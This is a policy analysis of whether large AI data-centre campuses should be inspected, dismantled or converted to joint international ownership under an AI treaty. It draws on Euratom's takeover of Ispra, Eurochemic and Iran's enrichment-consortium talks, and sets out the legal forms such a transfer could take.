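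The warning that foreign staff provide is also less useful when the host can misuse a facility quickly. With all its chips on one job, and at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, the example campus would take about ten days to perform 10^27 FLOP, the threshold for special approval in Forethought's draft treaty. The IAEA group hoped for months of warning, though its estimate may have been too optimistic even for uranium. Glaser calculates that a small centrifuge plant with low-enriched uranium already on hand could make enough weapon-grade material for four bombs in just over a week. In both cases, foreign staff make it hard for the host to cheat in secret, but other states still need a way to respond within days.

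Changing a campus's owner doesn't reduce the number of sites, which weakens the claim about fewer, larger sites. To reduce the number, the joint project would also have to close other campuses or merge them into the one it had acquired. The IAEA group accepted that inspectors with a fixed budget can watch a few plants more carefully than many, but it listed this as an advantage of building new joint plants and left it off both lists for conversion.

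Large campuses are already the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000. Sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to detect. Converting New Carlisle or Colossus 2 would do nothing about the small sites where a state might hide forbidden work.

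Large sites aren't always inspected, either. Glaser found that enrichment plants were getting larger on average while the share of centrifuge plants under safeguards was likely to fall. The big new plants were in nuclear-weapon states, and the IAEA lacked the budget to inspect many of them. Large sites do have one clear advantage, which Scher and colleagues mention. Other states can disable a few large sites more easily than many scattered ones, and this also doesn't require a change of owner.

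### Whether joint ownership attracts members

Past experience gives little support to the claim that states will join in return for part-ownership. Between 1975 and 1987, governments conducted five major studies and negotiations on joint nuclear facilities and supply guarantees, including one evaluation with 66 countries. The studies generally found joint arrangements technically feasible and, on the energy forecasts of the time, economically attractive. For countries with fairly large nuclear programmes, a regional reprocessing centre could have required 40–60% less investment than national plants. One study suggested that such centres could grow out of existing national plants, but nobody built a regional centre.

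The IAEA group gives several reasons, mainly that governments could not agree on what a country had to promise before it could take part. Countries that wanted to recycle plutonium also had different priorities from those that did not, and worried more about suppliers cutting them off. As nuclear plant construction later slowed in much of the developed world, the fear of plutonium spreading everywhere faded.

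The falling price of uranium also undermined the economic case. The study of regional centres assumed a price of $40 a pound and calculated that even a joint plant would be uneconomic at $30. The price fell below $30 within three years. Pellaud considered the lack of political will the main reason for failure, while a 1997 symposium blamed a clash between governments, which wanted legitimacy and public support, and industry, which wanted commercially viable plants.

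An AI agreement would face the same argument over entry conditions. It would also face a price risk, because a purchase that makes sense at today's chip rents could prove too expensive if rents fell. But demand for AI computing is growing quickly, whereas nuclear demand fell short of expectations.

Potential members may also have more to gain from sharing an AI campus than from sharing an enrichment plant. In 2009 Glaser found little interest in joint enrichment among the countries it was meant to help, largely because they could already buy what they needed. About 80% of nuclear power came from countries with their own enrichment plants or a share in a consortium. AI computing is much more concentrated, and most of it is in the US. A guaranteed share of a large campus would give many governments computing power they could otherwise only rent from companies that another government can order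 to stop supplying them.

It is less clear what a campus's present owner would gain from converting it. Glaser thought the debate should focus more on converting existing plants, but saw little incentive for their owners to give up control and no obvious way to create one. The US would be in the same position as those owners with Abilene or New Carlisle. It might agree to convert them in return for something large, such as Chinese limits on AI that it could verify. If the main obstacle is fear of going first, a simpler remedy that doesn't require anyone to transfer a campus is an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, as Leahy and Alfour suggest.

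The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, written largely by scientists from the American bomb project, argued that inspecting national sites could never be enough, because national rivalry in dangerous work would create fears too great for any inspection system to contain. It proposed that an international organisation take over that work. Governments ignored the advice, and eight more countries now have nuclear weapons. Even so, the 2005 group, which had decades of inspections to draw on, ranked inspection ahead of joint ownership. For AI, the 1946 argument seems most persuasive where inspectors can't tell permitted from forbidden work, such as experiments that make a system both safer and more capable. It is less persuasive for a campus that only serves finished models to customers.

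### Objections to a joint owner

A joint project could lose control of an AI just as a company could. If a cap exists because nobody knows how to build the most capable systems safely, changing who owns the campus doesn't solve that problem. But Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a national or allied project may be safer because it would be under less pressure to deploy quickly than companies, which face competition, shareholders and limited cash.

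But this reply shows only that a joint project could wait, and the project might still choose not to. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which deals with a project under the US government, warns that a central project without enough caution and security may do more damage to national security than the present arrangement. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep a converted campus out of frontier training until there is evidence that the training is safe. It is a much weaker reason not to use the campus for science or for running models that are already in service.

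The strongest argument for dismantling is the risk of breakout, in which a state abandons the agreement and uses the chips that survived it. Scher and colleagues estimate that without existing chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary AI infrastructure. That would give other states plenty of time to intervene.

That estimate depends on governments shutting down the supply chain as well as the campuses. If chip factories keep running, a state can replace a dismantled campus much sooner. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI build times of around four months for the fastest frontier data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. With new chips on sale, destroying those at the example campus might delay a determined state by about a year. Scher and colleagues weighed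 the benefits of existing AI against the shorter breakout time and proposed keeping the chips under inspection. Conversion also preserves those benefits but leaves the breakout time shorter, and in that respect it is no safer than inspection unless the partners can also stop the chips remotely.

A single owner would concentrate power. Belfield objects to a national project on these grounds, because a government could misuse it to undermine democracy at home. Finke raises the possibility that a single global project could become more powerful than a member state. Supporters can reply that power would also be concentrated without an agreement, since Scher and colleagues think control of superintelligence would then probably rest with between one and ten people. Sharing control among several governments with real vetoes would be an improvement.

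Whether conversion creates a monopoly, and who controls it, depends on how many campuses the joint project takes over and who has the votes. A project that held every large campus would be a monopoly, while one that held a single site among several inspected national ones would not. If one member also had a majority of the votes, as the US would in Forethought's plan, the monopoly would be close to a national one with foreign investors.

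The last objection is that more members mean more spies, and this risk is greater for AI than for uranium enrichment. The IAEA group noted that nobody could reproduce some 20 years of centrifuge experience in a few years, even with access to designs. Someone who steals model weights needs no such experience, only enough chips to run them.

Three points partly answer this objection. First, inspection also leaks secrets, as Scher and colleagues admit about their own treaty. Second, security is already poor. Leahy and Alfour complain that AI companies publish key techniques, neglect the protection of their systems and lose staff to Chinese competitors. Third, partners can work with equipment they aren't allowed to open. Glaser judges this "black box" method workable for centrifuges, and a campus could likewise let foreign staff run power, cooling and monitoring without access to the weights.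 However, the method brings back the conflict in the IAEA's lists, because staff who see less will also detect less. For frontier models, the objection is still serious enough that a project with rival states as members should probably start with work that doesn't need secret weights.

### Choosing for a particular site

Together, the four claims favour keeping most campuses open, but they often don't favour changing who owns them. Governments can decide on a site by asking, in this order, what it will be used for, whether they can separate it from military work, and whether inspection alone would be enough. The order matters because designing a joint board is pointless if foreigners may not enter the building.

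The intended use settles a good deal:

| Use after the agreement | What inspectors can check | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | The size of a run, but not easily what the model will do or who will benefit | Convert if the agreement allows such training at all |
| Inference | Whether the site is training instead, especially if connections between chips are slow | Inspect |
| Safety research | The amount of computing, but not easily whether the work also improves capabilities | Convert, or set aside a joint section |
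| Other science | Users, projects and amount of computing | Inspect, with a contract for shared time |

Inspectors can confirm that a campus is used only for inference, but some models may be dangerous to run. Leahy and Alfour describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos as already superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Checking for hidden training does not give governments a say over which models run and for whom. They could get that say through licences or through votes in a joint project.

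Military work on a campus needs its own building, network and staff, and ideally its own power supply, so that foreign partners can examine the rest of the site without learning secrets. This work must also count towards the cap, because otherwise a government could move forbidden work into the military building and classify it as defence.

Inspection alone is enough if inspectors can measure signs of the forbidden activity, the host lets them stay continuously, and other states want restraint rather than a share of what the campus produces. If only the last condition fails, conversion makes sense, because inspectors can't give other states computing time or a vote. A host that refuses continuous inspection is unlikely to accept foreign engineers, so conversion probably won't work either, and the site should shrink below the cap or close. Dismantling is also the right choice when no permitted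 use needs so many chips, or when states are closing the chip factories too and want the longest possible warning of breakout.

### Two campuses compared

Suppose the example campus has only commercial customers. It is then easy to separate from military work, and the choice depends on the agreement. If the agreement bans frontier training everywhere, the campus can keep serving customers, with inspectors on site and slower connections between its chips. A joint project would gain little from buying the site unless its members badly wanted the computing time.

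If the agreement instead reserves frontier training for a joint project, the same campus is a good candidate for conversion. Inspectors could confirm that a run stayed within its limit, but the partners would also want to decide whether to do the run at all, see the safety tests and share the resulting model. They would still have to answer the objection about losing control. A sensible joint project would begin with inference and research on existing models, and make larger runs depend on the results.

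Suppose a second campus of the same size has one building for classified government work. If that building is like the newest ones at Abilene, it has roughly 123,000 H100 equivalents. The rest of the campus could follow the same path as the first campus, provided the government gave the classified building a separate network and staff. START I, the 1991 arms control treaty between the US and the Soviet Union, is a precedent for this kind of separation. It kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch facilities, and Scher and colleagues cite this as a way to make monitoring easier.

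The classified building would remain a problem because, on the same efficiency assumptions as before, its chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in about three months. Foreign states could measure its power use from outside, but they could not tell from that whether the chips were training a frontier model or analysing satellite pictures. The government could remove chips until the building had too few to matter, or it could slow the connections between the chips and let inspectors check the cabling without seeing any data. If it refused both, other states would have to treat the building as an unmonitored national site, whoever owned the rest of the campus. If the classified work ran across all the buildings and the government would not move it, the campus would fail the test of separation. It could not then be converted, and the other states would have to negotiate over the size of the campus.

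## National sites that have been handed over before

Nobody has converted an AI campus, but in 1961 Italy handed its only nuclear research centre to an organisation of six European countries. The centre, at Ispra on Lake Maggiore, kept working during the handover and is still a European site. Conditions were nearly ideal, since the host was willing, the partners were allies and the research was civilian. Even so, the handover took almost three years, and Italy and its partners were still settling the costs nearly half a century later.

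### Why Euratom wanted an existing site

In 1957 Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, to help build up their nuclear industries. The treaty required Euratom's executive, the Commission, to create a joint research centre and to carry out a five-year research programme by the end of 1962.

The Commission could build the centre from nothing or take over one that a member state already had. *Nuclear Settlers in a European Land?* (Gerlini, 2024) reconstructs the debate from Euratom's archives. Jules Guéron, the French chemist who directed Euratom's research, set out the options in April 1958 and came to favour a takeover because it would save time and scarce technical staff. He thought the state giving up its centre would also benefit, by hosting a prestigious institution and a larger laboratory than it could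 afford alone. He also thought that handing over a working centre was a much deeper commitment than promising to help develop a vacant plot.

Pierre Mathijsen, a legal adviser at Euratom, gave similar reasons three years later in *Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom*. He wrote that the Commission was legally free to build but could not justify doing so on technical grounds when "so many installations were standing idle or unfinished" in the member states. Euratom also needed to make its mark quickly.

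Guéron called the takeover a "European naturalization" and attached conditions to it. The original owner would stay on as a privileged tenant for a transitional period. For at least five years, the state could not create a new national centre without Euratom's approval. Guéron worried about competition between the joint centre and national ones. A state that opened a new laboratory could easily have drawn its best people back. He also wanted a geographical balance, so the country with the research centre should not also have the Community's headquarters.

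### The sites that France and Germany kept

Guéron ruled out Saclay, the large French centre near Paris, without asking for it. It was too big for Euratom's budget and closely tied to the French nuclear weapons programme.

He himself preferred Grenoble, and he negotiated with France separately while the Commission was still debating. Then Charles de Gaulle, who disliked supranational bodies, returned to power in June 1958. Early in 1959 Étienne Hirsch, another Frenchman, became president of the Euratom Commission. When Hirsch raised Grenoble with Francis Perrin, the high commissioner of France's atomic energy agency, Perrin broke off the talks.

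Hirsch and Guéron turned next to Karlsruhe. The German authorities declined because, as Gerlini puts it, they were having enough trouble "Germanizing" it, but they agreed to host a smaller laboratory for transuranic elements, which are heavier than uranium and include plutonium. The Belgian centre at Mol was technically suitable, but the Belgian government mainly wanted the Community's headquarters.

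That left Ispra, where a centre was still under construction around Ispra-1, an American research reactor that Italy's national nuclear committee had bought. The reactor opened on 13 April 1959, and on 28 April Euratom's scientific committee agreed to take over the site. Perrin, who had refused to part with Grenoble, strongly supported the choice, which Guéron described as "faute de mieux" (for want of anything better).

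Ispra took 40% of Italy's nuclear budget, so Italy could not easily spare it. But the Italian government had been competing for the joint centre since 1958, against offers from the Netherlands, France and Belgium. It first offered land near Ispra, and agreed to give up the national centre itself only when it became clear that Euratom would not have time to build.

### A 99-year lease

Accounts differ on what Italy gave. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Italy sold the centre for 90 years. The Community bulletin *What has Euratom achieved so far?* (Communauté européenne, 1960) describes the site as "granted".

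Italy leased the site to Euratom rather than selling it or giving it away. The agreement was signed in Rome on 22 July 1959, and its text is in Senato della Repubblica's *Approvazione ed esecuzione dell’Accordo fra il Governo italiano e la Commissione europea* (1960), the bill that asked the Italian parliament to approve it. Article 1 makes the centre and about 160 hectares of land available to Euratom for 99 years, at a symbolic rent of one unit of account a year (a little over 600 lire). The ministers who presented the bill called this the traditional formula of a 99-year lease. If Euratom took over on the 181st day, as the agreement provided, the lease began in about September 1960 and will end in 2059.

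The European Union still relies on that lease. The 2013 *JRC Ispra Site Environmental Legal Statement* cites the 1959 agreement as the basis on which the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, uses the fenced site. The Commission also owns some land nearby.

Euratom had chosen a takeover to avoid building, but most of the centre did not yet exist. Under the agreement, Euratom was to receive about 48,000 square metres of laboratories, of which only 5,000 would be ready within the first three months.

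Italy promised to finish the buildings, at a cost of up to 9 million units of account. The agreement valued Italy's earlier spending at another 6 million. Euratom promised 24 million for equipment and 16 million for running costs, both up to the end of 1962. (Gerlini says Euratom invested less than Italy, but these figures contradict that.) The ministers argued that the deal was a bargain because Italy had to pay 23% of Euratom's research costs wherever the centre went, and now 25 billion lire of that spending would take place in Italy. *Approvazione ed esecuzione dell’Accordo fra il Governo italiano e la Commissione europea* (Santero, 1960), the report of the Senate's foreign affairs committee, includes a note from the finance committee. Some of the finance committee's members doubted the economic benefits and would have preferred a joint centre separate from Ispra.

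The terms made Italy the privileged tenant Guéron had wanted. Italian staff would run the reactor for two years after the transfer. For at least four years, a committee of three Italian and three Euratom members would plan the experiments, and the Italian programme's experiments would have priority. No Italian employee would move to Euratom unless the employee, the national committee and the Commission all agreed.

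Guéron did not get his ban on new national centres. The preamble instead records Italy's intention to intensify its own nuclear research. He had feared that a host would compete with the joint centre, but the ministers were addressing the opposite concern, that a host might rely on the joint centre instead of doing its own research.

### Ratification and the move

The Italian public learned of the transfer from the newspapers on 30 May 1959. Most of the articles in the following weeks were hostile, and critics complained that Italy was losing its only nuclear centre after spending billions of lire on it. In parliament, opponents accused the government of giving the centre as a present to the other five countries. *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (Guzzetti, 1995) quotes a later reply by Felice Ippolito, then secretary general of the national nuclear committee, who argued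 that the centre was still partly Italian because Italy belonged to the community that had received it.

Parliament took until the end of July 1960 to ratify the agreement. Mathijsen called the delay a serious handicap for Euratom's research and pointed out that the Commission, which had the legal authority and the money, could do nothing about it.

| Date | Step | Months since Guéron's note |
|---|---|---|
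| April 1958 | Guéron sets out the case for a takeover | 0 |
| April 1959 | Euratom's scientific committee agrees to take Ispra | 12 |
| July 1959 | Italy and Euratom sign the agreement | 15 |
| July 1960 | The Italian parliament ratifies it | 27 |
| March 1961 | Euratom takes over the centre | 34 |
| January 1962 | Euratom absorbs the remaining Italian research groups | 45 |
| March 1963 | Euratom takes over the reactor | 58 |

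(An appendix to a later settlement dates the last step to March 1962, but 1963 fits the two years in the agreement, and Guzzetti gives it too.)

The first Euratom staff arrived in July 1960, months before the formal transfer. The Italian government appointed Gerhard Ritter, the German whom Euratom had chosen as director, to direct the Italian staff as well. One person could therefore manage both groups before Euratom had any legal right to the site.

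Former employees recalled that the newcomers to Ispra found no furniture, not even chairs. Italian staff leaving for other national centres had taken them, along with "other essentials". The agreement required the two sides to draw up a detailed inventory of movable property before the transfer, but this evidently didn't prevent the removals. The former employees, whose recollections Gerlini uses with some caution, also say that real research could not start until mid-1961, when the five-year programme had about 18 months left.

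Housing was a bigger failure. According to Gerlini, Italy was supposed to provide 400 flats by May 1961 and 1,500 by the end of that year. Euratom's management booked about 150 hotel rooms, and buying 50 maisonettes made little difference. The shortage lasted until staff began to build their own homes in the mid-1970s. The Italian ministers had promised parliament that the housing would cost the state nothing, because the nuclear committee would borrow the money and recover it from market rents. That promise helped win support for the agreement in Italy, but it left nobody with a budget to fix the problem when the flats were not delivered.

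Relations with the neighbours stayed slightly tense for decades. Local people complained that the centre's well-paid staff had pushed up property prices and did not pay the family tax.

### The reactor goes back to Italy

Ispra-1 shut down permanently in 1973. The 1959 agreement covered building and running the centre but not who would dismantle it. In 1999 the Commission began a programme to clean up its old nuclear installations, and who should pay became a pressing question.

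Italy and the European Commission could not work out from their records how to divide responsibility for closing down the nuclear installations at Ispra. Italian bodies had used the site for their own nuclear programme as well as for joint research, and had left behind irradiated fuel and equipment. Most of the contracts, especially those from the 1960s to the 1980s, did not specify who was responsible for the closure. The two sides therefore negotiated an exchange of services instead of calculating each one's share, and signed the agreement on 27 November 2009. *Ratifica ed esecuzione dell’Accordo transattivo fra il Governo della Repubblica italiana* (Senato della Repubblica, 2019) contains the text.

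Italy agreed to dismantle the Ispra-1 reactor at its own expense, as compensation for the costs of its past research at the site. Italy also owns the resulting waste, part of which the Commission treats and stores there for the time being. Both sides gave up any further claims over that research.

The settlement also covers the Commission's own nuclear waste at Ispra, which is due to go to a national repository by 2028. The Commission will pay the same disposal rates as Italian public operators, and Italy will become the owner on delivery. If Italy has no repository by then, it will still take ownership of properly treated waste on 1 January 2029 and pay for its temporary storage, unless the Commission is late with its own part of the work. The Commission also owes a fixed €6 million, in 2009 money, to cover its share of the risk that the rules for accepting waste change and Italy has to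 treat it again. It owes this sum whether or not the rules change.

Italy was supposed to take over the reactor's permits within a year, but the settlement came into force only on 22 May 2019. On 26 September that year the Commission signed ownership of the reactor over to Sogin, the Italian state company that dismantles nuclear plants, as World Nuclear News reported in *Sogin takes on research reactor for decommissioning*. By then the reactor had been shut down for 46 years. Sogin began emptying the reactor's pool of about 200 cubic metres of water in February 2021.

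The Commission still has much to clean up at Ispra and its three other nuclear research sites. In March 2026 it awarded a contract worth about €97.6 million for work there, according to Nuclear News' *Amentum-led JV contracted to clean up European nuclear research sites* (2026).

### Petten

Petten, in the Netherlands, is one of those other sites. The Dutch government assigned it to Euratom in July 1961. Euratom had planned to build its own high flux reactor, which produces an intense stream of neutrons for testing materials. In 1960 it decided instead to "Europeanise" national projects, in Guzzetti's phrase, and took on the Dutch project.

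Guzzetti describes how delays at Ispra helped persuade Euratom to spread its joint centre over several countries and share the costs with each host. The Netherlands had offered to host a high flux reactor as early as 1958, so at Petten, as at Ispra, Euratom was dealing with a government that wanted its investment. The arrangement also gave more members a site of their own, which Guéron had opposed because he feared the centre would become too diffuse.

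### Iran's enrichment plants

Iran's uranium enrichment plants are a much harder case, because other states fear that Iran will use them to make a bomb. The idea of sharing them dates from about 2005, when, according to Responsible Statecraft, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told the United Nations that Iran was ready for a "serious partnership" with other countries in enriching uranium on Iranian soil. In 2023, the physicist Frank von Hippel and a former Iranian negotiator, Seyed Hossein Mousavian, proposed a Middle Eastern consortium.

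The idea returned in the 2025 talks between Iran and the United States. RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program* attributes to Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, a plan for a consortium with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Iran's foreign ministry denied proposing it, according to Dawn. Later that month the US adopted a version suggested by Oman, under which a regional consortium would enrich uranium while the IAEA and the US monitored it.

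The US and Iran could not agree on where to put the consortium's enrichment plants. The US wanted them outside Iran (Axios, *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer*, 2025). An Iranian official then said that Iran could accept a consortium, but on its own soil (Axios, *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, 2025). *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) describes the American offer as a bridge that would let Iran enrich at low levels while other countries negotiated the new plants. The US goal was still no enrichment in Iran at all. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the offer on 4 June, saying that ending enrichment inside the country was "out of the question" (Sinaiee, *Island vibes?*, 2025).

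Iran and the United States both used the word "consortium", but only the Iranian proposal was a conversion. It would have left the centrifuges where they were and brought in partners, while the American proposal would have replaced them with new plants elsewhere. The Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* argues that such schemes tend to come up when talks stall, and that they save face without solving the underlying problem. That seems right about 2025. The vague term let both sides keep talking, but the US cared most about the centrifuges being on Iranian territory, and new shareholders would not have changed that.

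The US and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that an interim deal in June called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium but left the future of its nuclear programme to later talks. In November, Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), citing Al Arabiya, reported a Qatari and Pakistani plan to limit enrichment in Iran to 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations. If this second-hand report is accurate, the mediators have gone back to limiting what the plants do, which doesn't require a new owner. Iran's security chief has meanwhile insisted that the country's enriched uranium will not go abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

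### Eurochemic

A joint site can also become national. Thirteen European countries founded Eurochemic in 1957 as a jointly owned company to reprocess used nuclear fuel and built its plant near Mol in Belgium. The plant opened in 1966 and handled about 220 tons of fuel.

According to the site's history at eurochemic.be, the plant could process at most 60 tonnes of uranium a year and was soon too small to compete with the large plants that some countries were building for themselves. The company shut the plant at the end of 1974. The Dutch government left the company in 1975 and the Turkish government in 1980. More than 190 employees stayed to maintain the installations in case they reopened.

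Belgium agreed in 1978 to take over Eurochemic's site. Eurochemic's *Activity Report 1981* (1982) describes the convention, which provided for the site's transfer to a Belgian company or public body and set out Eurochemic's remaining obligations to Belgium. Eurochemic had to treat its waste before it could leave. By the end of 1981, it had sealed about 1,400 cubic metres of medium-level waste in bitumen, and a chemical reaction had burned the contents of four drums.

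Thirteen countries had founded the plant together, but in 1984 the site passed to Belgoprocess, a new Belgian company that was meant to restart reprocessing and eventually dismantle the plant. Two years later, according to eurochemic.be's *Press kit Successful decommissioning*, the Belgian government ordered its radioactive waste agency to buy all the shares in Belgoprocess. The plant had by then become a Belgian clean-up project.

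### What carries over to AI campuses

The states that handed over sites had not finished building them and wanted outside money. France kept Saclay because of its military work. It also kept Grenoble, though it had no such obvious reason to. Judging by these cases, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene are poor candidates because they are running and have paying customers, and the US government has good reason to see them as strategic assets. A government with a half-built campus and too little money to finish it is more likely to agree. But such campuses are mostly in countries with less computing, and many would be too small to exceed a facility cap, so the states most willing to convert a site may not need to.

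Iran's case adds the risk that the host country will seize the site and use it against its partners, which nobody feared Italy would do with Ispra. Joint ownership of an American campus would leave the chips in the US, just as the Iranian plan would have left the centrifuges in Iran. If China worried about the campus, it would want a way to stop the chips or would want them located elsewhere.

Ispra's timetable would be far too slow for computing hardware. The 34 months from Guéron's note to the handover did little harm to a nuclear laboratory that was mostly unbuilt. If the record for computing capacity at one site keeps doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI has found since 2024, a campus that held the record at the start of a 34-month handover would have about a thirtieth of the record capacity at the end. More than a third of Ispra's 34 months passed between signature and ratification.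 Governments could save some of that time by copying Ritter's double appointment, so that the joint project's managers start work under the old owner's authority while parliaments debate.

The privileged tenancy also needs changing, because Italian experiments had priority on the reactor for at least four years, longer than many AI chips stay close to state of the art. An AI company with the same terms would have priority during the hardware's best years, and the joint project would get what was left. Giving the company a fixed share of the computing for a few months would be safer. Guéron's other condition, the ban on new national centres, matters more for AI than it did for Italy, because a company that sold its campus could use the money to build another. A facility cap that binds every national site would have the same effect without a special clause.

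At both Ispra and Eurochemic, the partners contributed to the clean-up but could eventually leave, and the host country was left with the site and its remaining waste. An AI campus leaves no radioactive waste, but it has long-term obligations such as electricity contracts, loans and equipment leases like Valor's at Colossus 2. The agreement that transfers a campus should state who pays these if the joint project closes or a member leaves. Italy and the Commission left the equivalent question open at Ispra in 1959, and when they returned to it, they could no longer determine the answer from the paperwork.

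## Transferring ownership of land, buildings and chips

At Ispra, Euratom dealt with one owner, the Italian state, and took one lease. A joint project that wanted the 1 GW example campus would have to deal with the developer, the financing vehicle and its lenders, and the AI company. It could buy out all of them, or settle for a narrower right that requires fewer of them to agree but gives it less control.

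### Five legal forms

| Legal form | What the joint project gains | What the old owners keep | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright purchase | Title to land, buildings and chips | The sale price; the AI company also keeps its lease unless the project buys it out | All the owners; lenders, unless the project repays them; any ground landlord |
| Long lease | Possession and use for a fixed term | Title, and the site itself when the lease ends | The owners and their lenders; the present tenant, who must leave or sublet |
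| Majority of the shares in the owning company | Votes over the company that holds title | A minority stake | The sellers; lenders, and any landlord or customer whose contract restricts a change of control |
| Title to the chips alone | Rent, and the hardware when the chip lease ends | Land, buildings and power; the AI company keeps the use of the chips | The chip owner's lenders and guarantors; the building's owner, for access |
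| Licence | A contractual right to use the chips or approve their use | Title and possession | The owner; customers who would lose computing time, and lenders who rely on their payments |

Outright purchase gives the joint project the most rights, and it allows the simplest way of dealing with lenders, which is to repay them. Repaying early can cost extra. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) lets a subsidiary of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, borrow up to $3.1 billion, and gives the lenders first claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns. If the subsidiary repays early, it owes a premium. In the first year this is a "make-whole" payment, normally based on the interest the lenders lose. The premium falls to 2% of the sum repaid in the second year and 1% in the third.

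On those terms, repaying the example vehicle's $17 billion of debt in the second year would cost about $340 million extra. The campus's servers and network lose about $430 million of book value a month if their owner writes them off evenly over five years. A joint project that has the money should therefore repay the lenders rather than spend months negotiating with them.

The buyer must also be legally able to own property. The IAEA's expert group noted in 2005 that putting a national reprocessing plant under international ownership would involve creating a new international entity. Governments that had not yet set up such an entity could buy through an ordinary company, but the company would later have to transfer everything to the new entity and might need the same consents again.

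Joint owners could buy all of a campus's land, buildings and chips without controlling its most important asset, the model weights. Scheinman argued in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2004, first published in 1981) that joint ownership brings no significant non-proliferation benefit by itself. Sharing a reprocessing plant would achieve little if each member could take its plutonium home and use it as it liked. Model weights are the equivalent of that plutonium, so the purchase contract needs a rule on who may copy them.

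A long lease works better for buildings than for chips. A 99-year lease like Ispra's would outlast about twenty generations of hardware. Commercial leases are much shorter. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes Lake Mariner, a campus where the cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings for Anthropic's use. Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options. Anthropic leases its chips for only five years.

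*GPU infrastructure*, a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes a shorter lease at a 2 GW project in Louisiana, which Meta and Blue Owl own through a joint venture. The lease runs for four years, with four-year renewals and a guaranteed residual value, which typically means that the tenant makes up the difference if the site is worth less than an agreed sum when the tenant leaves. This could suit governments that aren't sure their project will last, because they would know the most they could lose by leaving. But when they left, a campus above the facility cap would go back to a private owner, so the treaty would have to require the owner to shrink it.

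The joint project can gain control of the assets without transferring title by buying a majority of the shares in the company that owns them. The company keeps its permits, power contracts and debts, so the project pays only for the equity. All the shares in the example vehicle would cost $9 billion if they were worth what its investors put in, compared with $26 billion for the hardware.

Buying a majority of the shares only works where a separate company owns the campus. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Nobody would buy a majority of Amazon just to control its part of the New Carlisle campus, so Amazon would first have to move that part into a new company and then sell shares in the new company.

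Lenders also restrict share sales. Under CoreWeave's agreement, the parent company must own 100% of each company in the chain down to the borrower. Read literally, this requirement makes even the sale of a small stake in the borrower a default, and the lenders could then demand full repayment plus the premium. The requirement does not cover changes in who owns the parent's shares, although the parent's guarantee has separate triggers.

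If the joint project bought only the chips, it would take the vehicle's place as the owner of hardware at someone else's site, much as EuroHPC owns supercomputers that national centres host. But other companies may have rights to step in. In Anthropic's case, AI XPV Platform buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, using $34.5 billion of debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, backs $30 billion of that debt. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the hardware if Anthropic defaults. If the joint project bought the chips without changing these terms, a chip supplier could replace the AI company as the user.

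A licence is the quickest form to arrange but also the easiest to lose. Under SpaceX's contract to supply Google with computing, Google keeps ownership of its models and data although SpaceX supplies the hardware, according to the SpaceX filing that robonomics quotes in *SpaceX*. A joint project could own its models on the same basis. But after December 2026 either party can end the contract on 90 days' notice, and a campus owner with that right could remove the joint project in three months. The licence would therefore need a fixed term and would have to bind anyone who bought the campus.

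Licences can also cause problems with lenders. If a customer's contract ends early, CoreWeave's subsidiary is immediately in default. If the contract is only suspended, the subsidiary has 90 days to find a comparable customer on similar terms. The joint project could be that customer, provided it paid a similar price and the lenders' agent accepted its credit.

A Clifford Chance briefing warns that attempts to change who controls existing sites to meet national sovereignty rules have historically failed. Developers now design ownership and contracts to meet such rules from the start. The briefing gives no examples, but the long list of consents required makes the warning believable. A government that may want to convert a campus later could require the campus's lenders, landlords and main customers to agree to this in the contracts they sign today.

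### Euratom's split between ownership and use

Euratom has separated ownership from use since its founding. Under Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), "Special fissile materials shall be the property of the Community." These are mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Article 87 gives states, people and companies an "unlimited right of use and consumption" of material they have properly obtained, but they must follow the treaty's safeguards and health rules, and Euratom's supply agency has an option to buy. Article 91 leaves ownership of all other property to national law, so a power company can own a reactor that runs on the Community's uranium.

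The Community doesn't have to raise money to buy the uranium. Article 89 provides for an account that credits a company with the value of material it produces or imports and debits the value of material it keeps. If a company imports €100 million of enriched uranium and keeps it, the two entries cancel out. If the uranium then loses a fifth of its value, the company bears the €20 million loss.

In practice, Community ownership has made little difference to the companies. For most of its history, the Euratom Supply Agency has let utilities and suppliers negotiate their own contracts, which it then signed. Material that a state is processing for weapons is outside the scheme, because Article 86 covers only material under Euratom's safeguards. When the UK left Euratom, whoever already had the right to use the material in Britain became its owner under the withdrawal agreement, and no uranium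 had to move.

Euratom's real power over companies comes from its safeguards. If a company breaks the rules, the European Commission can take away its nuclear material or place the company under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 the Commission did the latter to Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German fuel maker that had shipped uranium to the United States by mistake.

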